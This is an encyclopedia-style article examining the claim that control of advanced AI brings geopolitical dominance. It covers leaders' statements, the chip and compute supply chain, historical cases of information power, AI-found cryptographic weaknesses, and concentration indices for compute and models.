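# Control of AI as a source of geopolitical dominance

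## What the claim says, and what it takes to build advanced AI

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of geopolitical dominance is the thesis that whoever commands the most advanced AI will be able to impose their will on everyone else. Dominance here means one actor's lasting ability to get its way against the resistance of all the others, which is more than being the strongest. The thesis matters in practice because governments act on it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the idea of a race with China as central to the US administration's turn against AI regulation.

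"Advanced AI" in this debate mostly means large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains such models at or near the best current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

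### Who holds the view

Vladimir Putin stated the thesis in its most famous form on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl Region. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), a transcript of his opening remarks, puts the expected online audience at more than a million schoolchildren. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said, in the translation that *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) took from the Russian state-funded outlet RT. People who quote the line usually omit that Putin also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia, if it came to lead, would share its know-how as it shares nuclear technology. The remark was at least partly a warning from the president of a country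 that was not leading in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits it with moving AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

American leaders now make the claim more bluntly. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump announced in the same speech that US documents would use "super intelligence" for AI in general. A year earlier, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described a race for global dominance and stated, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." Democrats make similar claims. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind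 everywhere" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Some developers share the worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Xi Jinping describes China's aims for AI differently at home and abroad. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", and named high-end chips and basic software as technologies it had to master for itself, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In July 2026 he told a foreign audience in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Sharing AI could also help China gain the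 superiority it wants. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees the worldwide popularity of freely available Chinese models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

These speakers mean different things. Putin's "leader" is whoever has the best technology at a given time. Trump's winner is whoever finishes first, after which the contest is presumably over. The White House's "largest ecosystem" refers to how many people and firms build on American products, and a country could have that without the best model.

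### How developers build and run a model

A model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The developer's computers then process an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the developer trains the model on worked examples and on tasks that a program or a person can score, such as mathematics problems and software repairs. When training ends, the weights stay fixed and the developer can run the model for users, a process called inference.

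A rule of thumb gives the scale. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A good AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so one chip would need nearly five centuries, and 10,000 chips about 17 days. Frontier models need a good deal more than this, and developers spend further computing power on experiments that never become products. Inference costs only about two operations per weight for each token, but the bill returns with every question from every user.

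That need for compute, the computing power developers use to train and run models, ties the software to a long physical supply chain. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) describes this chain as a stack in which models depend on compute, compute on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals.

The supply chain for advanced AI starts with minerals. Smelters make the silicon for chips from quartz, and other parts of the system need gallium, rare earths, graphite and copper. China is the main refiner of gallium, rare earths and graphite, a position it owes more to its factories than to its geology. Akimitsu points out that gallium, for example, has no deposits of its own and is a by-product of aluminium ores, which contain traces of it.

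Chipmaking is the most intricate stage, and its leading firms are in different countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is short enough to draw the finest features. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds those machines. Each AI chip also needs fast memory stacked close beside it, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC is also the main firm in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in a single unit.

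The finished chips go into data centres, which are warehouses of servers with fast links between the chips, cooling equipment and a power supply that can match a city's. The United States is the main host of AI data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the American capacity and rent it out by the hour as cloud services, and Alibaba does the same in China. China generates more electricity than any other country, so some analysts expect energy supply to give it an advantage.

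Most users don't handle any of this themselves. They send a request over the internet to a data centre, where the model produces an answer and sends it back. The weights stay on the provider's machines, and the provider can see the traffic, set the price and close the user's account. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can download, run and alter the model, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Chinese developers specialise in open-weight models. Applications, from coding assistants to military planning software, are built on top of the models.

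### Knowledge and infrastructure

"Control of AI" therefore covers two possessions, and a rival can acquire one far more easily than the other.

The first is knowledge: training methods, the weights, and the people who know how to produce them. It is easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, the invented model above takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Methods spread through publications. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000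 fraudulent accounts.

The second is infrastructure, which includes chip factories, chips, data centres and power lines. A data centre can't be downloaded like software. Building one takes years and great expense, and a rival can usually see it going up. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024) for the view that these traits make compute unusually easy to govern, because governments can detect it, count it and keep others from having it. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's edge over China comes more from its larger stock of compute than from its few months' head start in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and later more AI workers across the economy or the armed forces.

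The line between knowledge and physical resources is not perfectly clean. ASML's machines embody knowledge, yet competitors have failed for decades to reproduce them. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to industrial capacity, huge capital investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which engineers pick up by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Stolen model weights, meanwhile, are of little use without chips to run them. A country can also have many data centres and still depend on foreigners for every model it runs.

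### The argument in seven premises

Politicians tend to go from "we lead in AI" to "we shall prevail" without explaining the steps between. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it will last, and how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. Stated in full, the argument needs seven premises.

1. **Superior knowledge decides outcomes.** Those who know more, or who control how others come to know things, get what they want in war, trade and diplomacy. This ability is information power, and the premise ranks it above armies, money and territory.
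2. **Few actors hold advanced AI.** The relevant notion is concentration, the degree to which a few firms or countries hold most of a resource or market. If dozens of states had equally good AI, none could dominate by means of it.
3. **Their lead lasts.** A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. It might last because the leader has more compute, or because its AI helps to build the next generation of AI, a process that Amodei believes has already begun across the industry.
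4. **They can deny it to others.** Leaders can keep weights secret, close accounts or stop exports of chips. Whoever controls a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain or network from which they can cut others off, has the means. Xi expressed the same thought from the receiving end in 2013, when he said, as Nikkei Asia (2026) quotes him, that only a country with core technology in its own hands can "truly grasp the initiative in competition and development".
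5. **A leader can turn its lead into dominance.** Better models have to become better weapons, faster growth or irresistible bargaining power, and rivals have to be unable to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage: technological superiority sufficient for complete world domination.
6. **Having the best AI counts for more than using AI widely.** The alternative is that power follows diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, a military or the world. Then a country with second-best models in every factory might outdo the inventor.
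7. **States command what their firms hold.** Private companies own nearly all the frontier models and most of the data centres. For a national lead to be national power, the government must be able to direct them. Trump takes this for granted: US law enforcement agencies would rein in the sector if needed, he told the UN, according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026).

Only the second premise is mainly about present facts, which anyone with good data can check by counting the firms and comparing their chips, revenues and users. Others mix fact with forecast. Benchmarks can roughly measure today's lead, but whether it will last is a prediction. The record of export controls shows what denial has achieved so far, and a lawyer can list a government's powers over its companies, but we can't infer from either how firms or smugglers would behave in a crisis. The first and sixth premises generalise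 from history. We can test them against earlier wars and technologies, but applying them to AI assumes that AI resembles those cases. The fifth is almost entirely a forecast, since nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into dominance.

The argument needs all seven of its premises to be true. Someone who thought each premise 80 per cent likely, and independent of the rest, should give all seven together a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. But the premises are not really independent. AI that rapidly improved itself would make both a lasting lead and its conversion into dominance more likely, so the true figure could be well above 21 per cent. Weaker versions of the thesis also need fewer premises. The White House's version, which refers to having the largest ecosystem, can do without the sixth.

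People who hold these premises usually conclude that a state should seek to win before it seeks agreement. Trump said in September 2026 that winning would itself help to address AI's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Nine days later, after UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing", Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has openly accepted the risk, saying that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Imperfect alignment means that an AI's aims do not match those of the people in charge of it.

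The conclusion does not require certainty about the premises, because even a modest chance of a hostile power dominating the world could be reason enough to race. But not everyone who fears a rival's lead accepts the conclusion. Amodei wants democratic countries to slow their developers down together, keep America's lead while doing so, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too. Putting winning first also requires believing, beyond the seven premises, that a rival who has fallen behind will still be willing to sign an agreement, and on better terms than it would accept today.

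## Information power: does knowing more decide outcomes?

The idea that superior knowledge decides outcomes is older than the AI debate. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, and Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it its classic form in *America's Information Edge* (1996). They argued that the country best able to lead the information revolution would be "more powerful than any other", and that this country was the United States.

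### Awareness and attraction

Nye and Owens expected information to work through two channels, one of which is military awareness. Satellites and aircraft watch a large area, networks sort and relay what they detect, and precision weapons act on it. A force with all this can halt an attack at low risk to itself, which should deter attacks. Awareness also helps before any fighting starts. After the Cold War, governments often could not tell what was happening in a crisis or how much it mattered, and a country that could tell them would find it easier to lead a coalition. Nye and Owens called this shared knowledge an "information umbrella", after the nuclear umbrella that had tied allies to Washington. They thought sharing would also protect the American lead. Any state with enough money and will could buy the technology, so if America kept its knowledge to itself, others would have a reason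 to build their own systems.

The other channel is soft power, Nye's term for using attraction to get others to want what you want. They predicted that American broadcasts, business networks and culture would carry American ideals abroad, and that authoritarian governments that wanted the economic benefits of computers would have to accept the political effects too. Information, they wrote, "ineluctably democratizes societies".

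Nye and Owens's argument about that second channel has held up poorly. They cited China's failure to restrict fax machines as evidence that such efforts were hopeless. The Communist Party went on to build a censored internet, used it to watch its citizens, and presided over decades of growth. Military awareness improved much as they expected, but their examples of its diplomatic value look weaker now. They credited the 1995 Dayton peace agreement for Bosnia partly to American maps and monitoring, but NATO had also just bombed the Bosnian Serbs, who were losing ground to Croatian and Bosnian government troops. They praised American intelligence for uncovering North Korea's nuclear programme and enabling a detailed agreement to dismantle it. That agreement collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

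Nye revised his own view in a 1998 article with Robert Keohane, which separated free information, which people give away, from commercial information, which they sell, and strategic information, which helps its holder only while competitors don't have it. They argued that free information had become so plentiful that attention and credibility were now scarce, and that a government caught spreading propaganda could lose both. In *The Future of Power* (2011), Nye wrote that power was moving between states, chiefly from West to East. It was also spreading from states to companies, campaigners, criminals and terrorists, as cheap computing let these groups do things that only governments could once afford. He still expected states to be the strongest actors, but doubted that any of them could dominate cyberspace as a navy can dominate the sea.

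AI only partly fits this account. Training a frontier model costs far more than the activities Nye had in mind, which favours large states and firms. But once a model is published, it spreads as easily as any other file.

### Power over what others can know

In *States and Markets* (1988), the British political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to get another actor to do something it would not otherwise do, from structural power, the ability to set the terms on which everyone else has to operate. In her account, structural power rests on security, production, finance and knowledge. The "knowledge structure" determines what people find out, how they store it, and who passes it to whom and on what terms. Strange thought scholars had neglected this form of power because it is hard to measure and often lies in the ability to withhold knowledge. Her main example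 was the medieval Church. It had no large army, but its clergy controlled much of Europe's learning and, as believers saw it, the way to salvation.

A country can have information power in Strange's sense without knowing any particular secret. An AI developer decides what to train a model on, which questions it should refuse and who may open an account. Once millions of people use that model for research and writing, those decisions affect what they learn, whether or not the developer intends to influence them. Chinese chatbots that will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre are the clearest example.

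The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, present the modern version of this idea in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 20 October 2026. They describe China and the United States as empires of a new type, whose possessions include knowledge itself. According to Infobae's summary, *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the two countries set the terms of all future scientific and intellectual progress because they control the models, chips, infrastructure and capital behind advanced AI. Everyone else becomes a dependent user, including governments, which may run public services on models they cannot inspect.

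The essay expresses much less confidence that such empires last. Its central warning is that a great power can manage two of technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare at home, but hardly all three. Huxiu (虎嗅网) sets out this trilemma in *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), in introducing a Chinese translation. The essay's example is Britain. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. The essay describes the same squeeze in the United States, which in 2024 paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt and about $874 billion for defence. Being able to afford the race may therefore matter more than being first to build human-level AI. Ferguson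 had been moving towards this view for some months. In June, Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) had called money and physical limits the only constraints on two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

Andrew Watt, an economist, objects that the trilemma confuses finance with real resources. He argues that the United States owes dollars, which it issues, so its debts call for prudent policy but cannot ruin it as debts in a foreign currency can ruin a smaller country. He is right about default, but part of the trilemma remains, because a government that can always find dollars may still run short of electricity and engineers. The American experience of the 1960s supports the trilemma's critics more than the British case does. The United States sent astronauts to the Moon, kept armies in Europe and Asia and created Medicare in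 that decade, although inflation and a run on the dollar followed. AI could also loosen the constraint if it speeds up growth as its developers expect, but the strain will be worst if the spending comes years before the returns.

### Resources and outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from using "power" in two senses. It can mean the resources an actor has, such as troops, money, satellites and AI models, or the outcomes it gets. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in the second sense in 1957, as one party's ability to make another do what it otherwise would not. Nye called turning resources into outcomes "power conversion", and it can fail. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt list the resources that the two AI empires control, but dominance, as a lasting ability to get one's way, depends on outcomes.

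The premise then has a strong and a weak reading. In the strong reading, information determines outcomes, so the side that knows more should normally win even when it is behind in other respects. In the weak reading, information helps a side that also has the means and the will to act. Nye and Owens's phrase "force multiplier" fits the weak reading, since there has to be some force to multiply. Repeated cases in which the better-informed side lost would refute the strong reading. The weak reading is harder to test, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same side had known less.

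Codebreakers warned Allied commanders of two major attacks during the Second World War, with different results. In May 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park gave General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence of Crete, the plan and date of a German airborne invasion. The paratroopers landed on 20 May, and by 1 June the Allies had lost the island. Freyberg had almost no aircraft and too few radios, and historians still argue over whether he misread the warning. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii read enough of Japan's main naval code to tell Admiral Chester Nimitz that an attack on Midway was coming. Nimitz had three aircraft carriers to meet it. In the battle, which began on 4 June, Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one.

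In the Atlantic, Britain read the U-boats' Enigma messages from mid-1941, lost the ability in February 1942 when the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machine, and regained it that December. Sinkings of Allied ships rose sharply during the gap, though partly because American ships were sailing without escorts and German codebreakers were reading Allied convoy signals. The U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May 1943, by which time the Allies had long-range aircraft, better radar and more escorts as well as the decrypts. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran and the official historian of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years, but he did not think it had won the war by itself. His estimate is hard to check, not least because the United States would have had atomic bombs to use against Germany from August 1945.

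The advantage lasted because Germany never worked out that Britain was reading Enigma. To protect the secret, Britain limited how it used the intelligence. Commanders sent reconnaissance planes over convoys whose position they already knew, so that the enemy would think the planes had found them.

**The nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949.** For four years, only the United States could build an atomic bomb. It first tested one on 16 July 1945, and Japan surrendered within a week of the second bombing, although the Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan in the same days. The monopoly achieved little against the Soviet Union. Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. An airlift supplied the city until Stalin lifted the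 blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have deterred him from shooting down the transport planes or advancing further west. But the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to deliver them, and President Truman did not want to use them again.

The American nuclear monopoly ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after it began. Days earlier, the CIA had put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet device closely copied. Historians usually credit them with saving the Soviets a year or two. The Soviets needed the rest of the time to obtain uranium and build factories. The bombing of Hiroshima had already made public the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible.

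**Iraq and Afghanistan, 1991–2021.** The 1991 Gulf War was the model for Nye and Owens's military channel. Coalition aircraft bombed for more than five weeks from 17 January, and a 100-hour ground war drove Iraq out of Kuwait by 28 February. Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. The coalition could see Iraqi units by satellite and aircraft, while Iraq could see very little. Finding Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers was one of the tasks that depended most on information, yet coalition aircraft hunted them throughout the war without one confirmed kill. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argued in 1996 that American technology had been so deadly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as digging in badly and posting no proper lookouts, and that a skilled army would have suffered far less.

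American forces had even more information in the later wars but achieved less. In 2003 they invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. They took Baghdad in three weeks but could not pacify the country, and had lost nearly 4,500 troops by the end of 2011. In Afghanistan, they watched the roads with drones and kept fingerprints and eye scans of much of the male population. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, their senior intelligence officer there, and two colleagues called American intelligence "only marginally relevant" to the overall strategy, because analysts studied bomb-makers and knew little about the villages. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, nine days after taking their first provincial capital. The United States had better information about where its enemy was, but it had misjudged whether Afghan soldiers would keep fighting after the Americans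 left, and the Taliban were willing to wait.

These cases contradict the strong claim. Crete alone is hard to reconcile with it, and the twenty-year war in Afghanistan is a counterexample. The cases support the weak claim, provided the knowledge suits the aim, since finding tanks in a desert requires different knowledge from governing a country. Someone who believes in AI dominance can reply that a decrypted message only provides information, whereas an AI system can also do the work, such as writing the attack software or running the factory. To that extent AI supplies part of the means, but the will to use them and the other side's will to resist would still matter.

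### A secret in the internet's mathematics

AI has produced strategic information in Nye and Keohane's sense. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two other attacks found with AI, neither of which affected systems in use.

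The encryption that protects websites relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very slow to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together. A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut to the solution, and programmers have to replace the method everywhere because they can't repair it like a software bug. In this case the replacements are "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and which the findings do not affect. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, told operators of the most sensitive US systems to "immediately accelerate" that switch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies have not named any algorithm, but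 Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with the NSA's text.

If the shortcut is practical, the holder of such a secret could read messages that their senders think are safe, and perhaps forge the digital signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software. To read messages, the holder must first intercept them, and may need a great deal of compute to break each key. An intelligence agency with taps on cables and years of stored traffic would therefore gain far more than an AI company with neither. Whoever learns the secret first can also be first to switch to safer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their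 switch in the first half of 2027, several years early.

These uses conflict because a government that keeps the shortcut secret to go on reading foreign messages leaves its own banks, hospitals and power stations exposed to anyone else who finds it. Washington has publicly chosen defence. But rival researchers now know from the warning that there is something to find, much as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

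How long the secret will keep depends on how many others are looking. Suppose that *n* rival teams search independently, each has a constant chance of success from month to month, and each would need *T* years on average. The expected wait until the first of them succeeds is then

*T* / *n*

If four rivals would each take an average of two years to make a discovery, the expected wait until the first one makes it is six months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the rivals are independent. Real teams read the same papers and train similar models, so their discoveries are likely to come in clusters.

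Past secrets of this type often lasted for years. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented what is now called RSA in 1973, four years before three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it. By 1974, IBM and the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 secret software flaws found that they survived for nearly seven years on average. But all these secrets date from a time when people did the searching. Two companies have now found weaknesses in what they call "recent months", though they have not said whether the weaknesses are the same. They add that American labs are not the only ones. If the discoveries came mainly from the models' general ability,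 a Chinese developer should be able to repeat them once its models are as good, so the secret would last about as long as the American lead.

Old messages stay vulnerable for longer. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and no change of standard protects what they have already copied. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the years until an adversary can break the old kind. There is a problem whenever

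*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a foreign ministry takes two years to switch to new encryption, and a rival finds a shortcut for breaking the old encryption in three. The names of the ministry's informants must stay secret for 20 years. If the rival recorded a list of names sent on the last day before the switch, it could read the list for 19 of those 20 years.

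## Concentration: who holds the chips, models and money

A secret like that lasts longer when few others have AI good enough to find it. The dominance thesis depends on few having it, but people who argue about concentration in AI are often counting different things. A count of firms shows whether customers have a choice of supplier, while a count of countries shows how many governments could hope to direct the technology. People can also look at a single layer of the supply chain, such as memory chips, which may have only three suppliers even if the rest of the industry is crowded.

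### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each holder's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring makes large shares count for far more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four. Since 2023, US merger authorities have treated markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

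A widely quoted estimate from May 2025 gave the United States 75 per cent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, which are groups of linked AI chips, and China 15 per cent. Suppose that ten other countries held 1 per cent each. The index is then

75² + 15² + 10 × 1² = 5,625 + 225 + 10 = 5,860

The newest figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, which also made the 2025 estimate. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The squares of those two shares add up to 5,284. The other 18 per cent adds next to nothing if many countries share it and 324 if one country holds it, so the index lies between about 5,300 and 5,600. That is roughly three times the merger threshold, and the same concentration as fewer than two countries with equal shares.

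The estimates of 75 and 72 were made with different methods, so the drop does not mean that the United States has lost ground. The older estimate came from a sample of known clusters, whereas Epoch now traces chips through customs records, which is possible because Taiwan packages almost all of them. The American share of new compute is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

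### Making the chips

Akimitsu calculated the index for most layers of the supply chain, mainly from 2025 market data. The index rises steeply from finished models back to the machines that make chips.

| Layer | Largest holders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57%; Samsung and Micron have the rest | 4,174 |
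| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud services, by revenue | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | Top firm, 19% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | Many developers | About 490 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Most public debate about AI monopolies is about model developers, the least concentrated layer.

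Akimitsu gives only the leader's share for some steps. Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors, but this figure comes from 2021 research, and TSMC has since started advanced production in Arizona. Analysts credit Nvidia with about 86 per cent of AI chips. Its share of the world's computing capacity must be lower, because Google designs its own chips, TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's TPUs had about a fifth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, equal to almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

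The supply chain's bottlenecks are spread from the Netherlands to China, and no country comes close to holding them all. Most of those outside China are in democracies with close ties to Washington. Together, these countries have close to a monopoly in advanced chips, but their combined share matters only if their governments act together. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

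### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is based on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. The five are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Google alone had about a quarter of the total. If the other four split their 46 per cent equally, the five would add 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150, to a concentration index that sums the squares of owners' percentage shares. Any less equal split would add more. Ownership is therefore only moderately concentrated by firm, but by country it is about as concentrated as a market with two suppliers.

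The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably more than a million, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI*. Much of the rest goes to other work. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A government that wanted to build a much better model quickly could therefore obtain a great deal of compute that its frontier developers are not using, if it could persuade or force the owners within its borders to give it up.

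Estimates of China's share of global computing power range from 5 to 21 per cent, mostly because they count different things. By Epoch AI's count of recorded sales, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. The 10 per cent in the customs-based figures refers to where chips have ended up since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and foreign rentals, and estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world total. Its central estimate is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The highest share comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who told a conference in September 2026 that China had 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent (Li 2026, *China's share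 of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). He was apparently speaking of computing in general, not only AI chips. Even his figures give a concentration index of more than 2,500.

Smuggled chips make up a large but uncertain part of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics show signs of the smuggling, as China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

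Chips also differ in quality. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adjusts for this by using peak speeds to convert all chips into H100 equivalents, but two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently if one has slower memory or slower links to other chips. Some data centres are also undisclosed, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as a minimum. Undisclosed sites would have to be very large to change the overall picture, though. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

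Compute can be assigned to a country by owner or by location, and even perfect data would not settle which to use. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American by owner and Malaysian by location, and each government has some power over it. The same problem arises throughout the supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the chain into 137 elements and found that Swiss-based companies hold positions in nine of them, while only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with production in four elements and Vietnamese companies in one. They point out that neither hosting production nor being home to the companies proves that a government is in control.

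### Models, money and researchers

AI development can be highly concentrated by country even when developers compete fiercely. Suppose twenty developers each have 5 per cent of a market. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 20 × 5² = 500, too low to worry a competition authority. If ten of them are American and ten Chinese, the index for countries is 50² + 50² = 5,000. Actual model releases come close to this pattern. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. That gives a country index of at least 4,040, eight times the figure for developers. Akimitsu puts the country index for 2026 at 5,539, but this is based on only 23 models.

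A concentration index can be high whether one country is far ahead or two rivals are evenly matched. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while the two countries release similar numbers of models, yet both distributions score far above the merger threshold. For the dominance thesis, the largest holder's lead over the next matters more than the index. Model counts also give a weak model the same weight as the best, and the best are still American.

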